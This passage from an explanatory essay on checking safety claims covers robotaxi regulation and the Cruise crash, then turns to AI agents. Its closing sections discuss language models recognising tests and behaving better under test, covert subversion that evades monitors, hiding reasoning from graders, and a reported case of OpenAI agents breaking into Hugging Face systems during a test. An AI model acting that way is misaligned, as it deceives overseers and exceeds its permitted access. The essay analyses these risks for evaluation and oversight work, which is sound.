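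Tesla's Cybercab shows how late a federal check can come. Tesla began offering rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 in these two-seaters, which lack the steering wheels, mirrors or brake pedals that cars typically need. The next day, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether they comply with federal rules, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). In effect, the agency is auditing Tesla's certification after passengers have already ridden in the cars. Under type approval, an authority would have had to decide whether the cars complied before the rides began.

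The investigation concerns the car's equipment. Even if NHTSA finds that the Cybercab complies with every standard, this will not show that its software can recognise a pedestrian.

The Standing General Order, NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Suppose a company reports ten airbag crashes. If its cars have driven five million miles, their rate is 2.0 per million miles, worse than Waymo's human baseline of 1.61, but if they have driven ten million, the rate is 1.0, which is better than the baseline. The public cannot tell which is true unless the company volunteers its mileage.

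Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven with the ADS engaged, whether the car had left its ODD, and whether remote staff were involved. In 2026, NHTSA asked for a three-year renewal of its authority to collect crash reports, with changes that the U.S. Department of Transportation says would reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Little would be lost by collecting fewer reports of minor damage such as scraped bumpers, but companies could easily provide a mileage total, which would make the remaining reports far more useful.

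NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Such guidance can help a careful developer, but it gives NHTSA no power over one that ignores it.

### California's permits

California adds the approval step that federal law lacks. A company needs one DMV permit to test cars without a driver and another to deploy them to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission.

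California's DMV relies largely on what applicants certify about their own vehicles when it grants permits, so a permit does not amount to type approval. The main advantage of the permits is that the DMV can suspend them quickly. Since July 2026, the state's police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV information that the company does not control.

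Carmakers dislike these differences between states, and the Alliance says fragmented rules add cost and delay. Consumer Reports wants federal rules to set a minimum and let states require more. As long as there is no federal standard for the ADS, removing the states' powers would leave nobody to approve a driverless service before it starts.

### The EU, Britain and China

The EU has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer submits documentation that its system is free of unreasonable risk, and an authority assesses it. The rules initially limited each type of passenger car to 1,500 vehicles per year, so a mistake by the authority could affect only a small fleet. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. The EU decided to lift the limit first for automated valet parking, where cars park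 themselves, according to recitals published by Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. Starting with slow cars in car parks is sensible, because their crashes are less severe and their surroundings are easier to control.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals most directly with selective disclosure. It makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold information the authorities require, and it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents independently. These powers are largely untested because the government still has to write the detailed regulations, as *UN automated driving regulation*, a note by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains.

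China also requires approval before sale. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. If those provisions include fixed tests, China's rules will be easier to enforce than the UN text. But developers may tune their systems to the tests, as they do with benchmarks.

### What regulators missed after the Cruise crash

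On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her. But the dragging was a failure of Cruise's software, and officials struggled to learn about it.

The fullest account is a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its owner, General Motors. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to show the dragging by playing the full video, and they did not mention it aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists received a version that ended before the car moved again.

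The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA had also omitted the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The Department of Justice took a harsher view of one report, which Cruise admitted in November 2024 was false and had been submitted to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission.

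Cruise had permits from two California agencies, so this case, which critics of self-certification often cite, is also a failure under a system of prior approval. Both kinds of regulator depended on the company to tell them what its car had recorded. Exponent engineers examined the data for the inquiry and found that a side camera had recorded the woman's legs throughout. Cruise had held this evidence on computers it controlled since the first night.

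The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company into which General Motors had put billions. But Cruise needed a permit to run its driverless service in California, and suspending the permit stopped the service at once. Enforcement after the fact can deter a large company only if it threatens a loss on the scale of that suspension.

A better reporting duty would have required the complete recording, from before the first contact until the car's final stop, and a written account of every movement in between. That way, officials would not have to discover the most important fact in a video call.

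### What an outsider needs to reproduce a claim

A safety claim is reproducible only if someone outside the company can start from the original records and reach the same result. Different claims rely on different records, and each kind of record needs a check independent of the company.

| Claim | Records needed | Check from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The cars crash less often than human drivers. | Every reported crash, including those left out of the count, and driverless miles by place, month and software version | Police and insurance records |
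| The simulator predicts what the real car does. | Paired results for every track run, including the failures | New track tests that an authority chooses |
| The detector meets its requirement. | Test images, labels, scoring code and the number of earlier attempts | Images that the developer has never seen |
| A repair worked. | Dates, software versions and number of encounters, before and after | School-bus cameras, road crews' logs and police notices |

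Even the IIHS researchers, who counted Waymo's crashes themselves, needed the company to supply its mileage. The Austin school bus case is a better example of an outside check because the school district had its own evidence of violations.

Comparing two separate lists can also help estimate how many events a company left out, including any missing from both. Suppose a company reports 50 crashes, the police record 40, and 36 appear on both lists. The company reported 36 of the 40 crashes known to the police, or 90%. If it reported the same share of all its crashes, the true total is 50 ÷ 0.9, or about 56, and it left out about six. The real number is probably higher, because minor crashes are likely to be missing from both lists.

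This method would not have exposed the problem at Cruise, because the company reported the crash but left out what happened next. To catch such an omission, a reviewer has to choose which reports to examine and compare them with the original recordings. If the recordings of 60 randomly chosen crashes all match the company's descriptions, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of its descriptions are wrong. Every crash with a serious injury needs its own check, because these crashes are so few that a random sample could miss them.

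Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish all of this. Recordings show the faces of passers-by, and a complete safety case reveals years of design work. The Alliance asks for confidentiality agreements with reviewers and redacted versions for the public, which is reasonable if the reviewers can see everything. This arrangement would not justify keeping crash counts, mileage or release targets secret, because these reveal little about how the software works.

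## Which claims a developer can defend

Even with complete records, an outsider can check a claim only if its wording makes clear what would count against it. They could check "The detector found 93% of the labelled pedestrians in this test set", but not "Our cars are safe", because the developer could describe almost any crash as part of a tolerable risk.

The table sets out five kinds of claims, from narrow to broad.

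| Claim | Evidence needed | Qualifiers that must stay attached | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test score:** the detector reached a certain score on a named dataset. | A run that others can repeat | Software version, dataset, scoring rule, number of attempts | A rerun with a different result, or wrong labels |
| **Component claim:** an AI component meets a stated requirement in stated conditions with stated confidence. | Separate, unseen encounters drawn at random from those conditions | The requirement, the conditions, the confidence level and what the figure averages over | Too many failures in new tests, or proof that the old tests did not represent the conditions |
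| **Release claim:** one software version poses no known unreasonable risk in one ODD. | A safety case with limits fixed in advance, and a reviewer who looked for counter-evidence | Version, ODD, date and the word "known" | One unacceptable risk that the safety case does not deal with |
| **Crash comparison:** a fleet had fewer crashes of a named type than a stated human baseline over stated miles. | Complete crash counts and mileage, and a baseline for similar roads | Crash type, places, dates, versions, miles, baseline and interval | Missing crashes, or a fairer baseline that removes the difference |
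| **General claim:** the cars are safer than human drivers. | Crash comparisons for every serious kind of harm, every group of road users and every type of road | Which harm, which drivers, which roads and which version | Hard to tell, because the developer can change the meaning after each bad result |

The claim in each row needs its own evidence. Waymo's published comparisons support claims about crash rates, even though outsiders do not know how well its pedestrian detector scores. An excellent detector score would not be enough to support such a comparison.

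### The pedestrian detector, claim by claim

Suppose a developer wants to describe a driverless taxi and its pedestrian detector. The ODD is streets in two cities, in daylight and in either dry weather or light rain, at up to 45 mph. The numbers in this example are invented.

A developer can defend, for example, the claim that version 7 of its software finds 4,650 of the 5,000 labelled pedestrians in a named test set, or 93%. The developer should also state how many versions it tried on that set, since the best score from many attempts is partly due to luck.

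The requirement for the component claim should reflect danger, and long runs of misses are far more dangerous than isolated ones. The detector therefore fails an encounter if it loses a pedestrian within 80 metres for half a second or more, and it must succeed in at least 99% of encounters. In 1,500 encounters drawn at random from the ODD, version 7 fails six, or 0.4%.

To allow for chance, the developer uses the upper limit for a count of six, which is 11.8. Dividing that by 1,500 encounters gives a failure rate of 0.79%, so the developer can claim 99% success with 95% confidence. With six failures in 1,000 encounters, the limit would be 1.18%, and the developer could not make the claim even though the observed success rate would be 99.4%.

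Three of the six failures involved wheelchair users, who appeared in only 30 encounters. If the true failure rate for them were 1%, three or more failures in 30 encounters would happen in about one of every 300 such tests. The 99% claim is still true on average but almost certainly false for wheelchair users, so the developer has to publish both results.

The developer cannot make the release claim until this problem is resolved. Its engineers could retrain the detector, or they could show that the lidar makes the car brake anyway. Suppose they switch off the detector's output on a test track and drive towards a dummy in a wheelchair 300 times, and the car stops every time. By the rule of three, the lidar backup very likely fails less than 1% of the time in those staged conditions. A reviewer might accept this result if it meets a limit the developer set beforehand. The word "known" has to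 stay in the claim, because nobody has tested every way a parked van could hide a wheelchair user from both sensors.

Next, the fleet drives 20 million driverless miles and has three crashes that injure a pedestrian. Human drivers on the same streets would have had ten. That is 70% fewer, with a 95% interval from 12% to 94% fewer. With a fourth crash, the interval would have just included no difference. The comparison also does not show that the detector caused the reduction, because the cars may drive more slowly than people do.

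The same record does not show that the cars are safer than human drivers in general. Human drivers on surface streets would have had about 0.44 fatal crashes over this distance, so the absence of a fatal crash is almost no evidence that the cars have a lower fatal crash rate.

| Claim | Sound wording | Unsound wording |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | "Version 7 found 4,650 of the 5,000 labelled pedestrians in test set T. We had tried four earlier versions on it." | "Our detector finds 93% of pedestrians." |
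| Component claim | "Averaged over our ODD, version 7 keeps track of the pedestrian in at least 99% of encounters (95% confidence). It failed in 3 of 30 encounters with wheelchair users." | "Our detector is 99% reliable." |
| Release claim | "On 1 June we knew of no unreasonable risk from version 7 in our ODD. We rely on the lidar to protect wheelchair users." | "Version 7 is safe." |
| Crash comparison | "Over 20 million driverless miles in two cities, versions 5 to 7 had 3 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Human drivers on the same streets would have had about 10 (interval: 12% to 94% fewer)." | "Our cars are 70% less likely to hit you." |
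| General claim | None at this breadth. The developer can list its crash comparisons. | "Our cars are safer than human drivers." |

A safety claim can be both short and accurate. This matters because a marketing department will fairly object that nobody reads the long versions and that the public needs a short answer. "Fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers on the same streets" is ten words long and specifies the harm, the comparison and the place. The developer can put the mileage and the interval directly underneath.

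### Steps that the evidence does not support

A more accurate detector can make a car more dangerous, although developers often treat a better component as a better car. Suppose version 8 of a detector raises the test score from 93% to 95% but takes twice as long to process each image, so it handles five images a second instead of ten. If the tracking software waits for three detections before it confirms a pedestrian, confirmation takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the car starts to brake six metres later. With braking at 6 m/s², a car that would just have stopped in time now hits the pedestrian at about 19 mph. Developers would find this problem in a closed-loop test but not in the detector's score.

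When a condition has been tested only a few times, it is easy to overlook that a claim about it goes beyond the evidence. In the example, 60 of the 1,500 encounters were in light rain, and version 7 passed all of them. By the rule of three, this excludes only failure rates above 5%. The developer has shown 99% success on average across the ODD, but showing the same for rain would take about 300 rainy encounters without a failure.

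When developers release a new version, they have to renew each claim, and the cost differs greatly:

- **Test score:** engineers can rerun the test set overnight.
- **Component claim:** they can replay the 1,500 recorded encounters almost as quickly. But if they studied the six failures while building version 8, those encounters are no longer unseen, and the developer needs new ones.
- **Crash comparison:** a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day needs 200 days to repeat the 20 million miles.

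Few developers will wait that long. The rest can make an honest claim by limiting it to versions 5 to 7 and explaining separately why version 8 should do at least as well.

The most tempting step is from "we have seen no failure" to "there is no risk". The rule of three already gives a limit above zero after any number of clean trials, and it assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If observers notice only a share s of the failures, the limit after n clean trials becomes:

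upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × s)

If 300 encounters produce no recorded failures but observers notice only 80% of failures (s = 0.8), the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.25%. If the logging software discards every encounter in which the detector never found the pedestrian, s is zero for these worst failures, and the record provides no evidence about how often they happen.

### What happens to developers who overclaim

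A product name is a claim with almost no room for qualifiers. California's DMV brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and a statement that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars needed an attentive driver then and still did when the DMV decided the case.

On 16 December 2025, the California DMV ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, according to SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case*. A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would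 not suspend sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026).

Tesla had already renamed Full Self-Driving to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name is still odd, since a car that fully drives itself needs no supervisor, but it now includes the most important qualifier.

Tesla argued that its marketing is constitutionally protected speech, that the DMV took statements out of context, and that the company had repeatedly warned drivers to stay attentive, according to Jacobs in *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing*. Drivers who read the warnings know what to do, so that argument has some force, but many people never read them, and people hear a product's name long before they see its warnings. Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling, claiming in its complaint of 13 February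 that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action by buyers who said Tesla had misled them into believing its cars could fully drive themselves. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the buyers lacked proof that everyone in the class had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. The court was deciding whether they could sue as a group, so its decision doesn't show that the statement was true.

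The most expensive outcome followed a crash: in August 2025, a Miami jury found Autopilot partly responsible for a death and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. The advertising case was a much smaller burden for a large carmaker, since it ended with a change of wording and no suspension.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes misleading marketing of this kind a crime. Ministers can list words and symbols that businesses may use only for authorised automated vehicles, and using them for any other vehicle is an offence. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse users about whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally. This offence applies whether or not a term is listed, so a company could not avoid it by inventing a new name. A warning in the manual might not help either if the advertisement itself is likely to confuse people.

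Both British offences and the California ruling concern whether a car drives itself at all. They do not set a standard for a company that exaggerates how much safer its driverless cars are than human drivers. Anyone challenging such a claim has to rely on general consumer law, and a court would have to examine the human-driver baseline and the confidence interval behind the claim.

### Software agents

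A software agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer, such as changing code or sending email. Some can work for days without supervision. Developers have begun to write safety cases for the models these agents use, but several rows of the table are hard to fill in.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, which for a robotaxi is its operational design domain. An AI agent has no settled equivalent, because each user sets a new task and the agent may encounter any file, website or program while doing it. Often the developer does not choose the setting, because the businesses that build products on its model decide which accounts and tools an agent can use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers companies that develop the most capable models but leaves out these businesses.

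When OpenAI's own staff used a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

A developer can partly substitute for an ODD by restricting what an agent can reach. An agent that can write to only one folder and has no internet access works in conditions that the developer can state and enforce. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for training the company's most capable models without live internet access. Restricting an agent's access also makes it much less useful, and a claim that depends on the restriction no longer holds once a customer connects the agent to a mailbox.

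AI agents that do office work have no equivalent of crash comparisons. Police and insurers record how often human drivers crash, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how often office workers delete the wrong database or send a file to the wrong person. Office work also has no natural unit like the mile, because one task may take a minute and another a week. A company that calls its agent "safer than a human employee" therefore has no human baseline to support the claim.

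### When the model recognises the test

A pedestrian detector processes a test image exactly as it would process the same image on the road, but a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The language model's test results may therefore not represent real use, even if the developer chose perfectly representative tasks.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to judge which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

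The experiment shows that models could recognise many tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or then behave better. If they do both, tests can greatly understate how often a system breaks rules. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, testers will see violations in 0.4% of all test tasks, a fifth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in that figure without correcting it.

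Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and run their full exhaust controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions in ordinary driving. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to examine records of its real work, which a developer can do only after people have started using the agent.

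### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI proposed that developers write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most capable models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

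OpenAI proposes that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Recognition is hard to measure because a model may recognise a test without writing "this looks like a test" in its reasoning. If training penalised such remarks, they could become rarer while recognition stayed the same. OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors.

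Other parts of the proposal would make a safety case easier to refute. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports these rules:

- Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
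- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a newly discovered problem could invalidate the safety case, the company must have a plan to pause all affected runs.

The dissent report resembles the counter-case that some safety engineers recommend for vehicles, and the automatic pause works like a safety performance indicator with a fixed consequence. Both improve on a document written only to justify a decision already made. But all the senior reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A sound safety case for a training run would support the claim that the run may continue, not that customers can safely use the finished agent. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then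 to the public.

That month, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The blogger thezvi quotes the claims in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and they are narrow enough to assess using the table.

| Claim | What would refute it | What a clean result would leave open |
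|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion. | Training episodes that rewarded the model for getting round a safeguard | Episodes that nobody examined |
| Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it. | One confirmed case | A model that recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | One confirmed attempt in the records | Attempts that the monitors missed |
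| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | A deliberately subversive model whose reasoning gets past the monitors | Kinds of subversion that nobody thought to plant |

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. If monitors would catch half of all attempts and flag none in a million sessions, the true rate could still be about six per million. If they cannot catch a particular kind of attempt, the absence of flags is no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

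Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Apollo's team of six has only four months. thezvi objects that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Apollo can reply that OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable, and that the reports will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

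An agent's developer can still make a useful claim if the claim keeps its qualifiers. An example with invented numbers might read: "In 3,000 coding tasks sampled from our employees' real work, without internet access, our monitor flagged no attempt by version 4 to bypass a restriction. The monitor catches 80% of planted attempts, so the true rate is very likely below one in 800." This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is least likely if the model conceals them.
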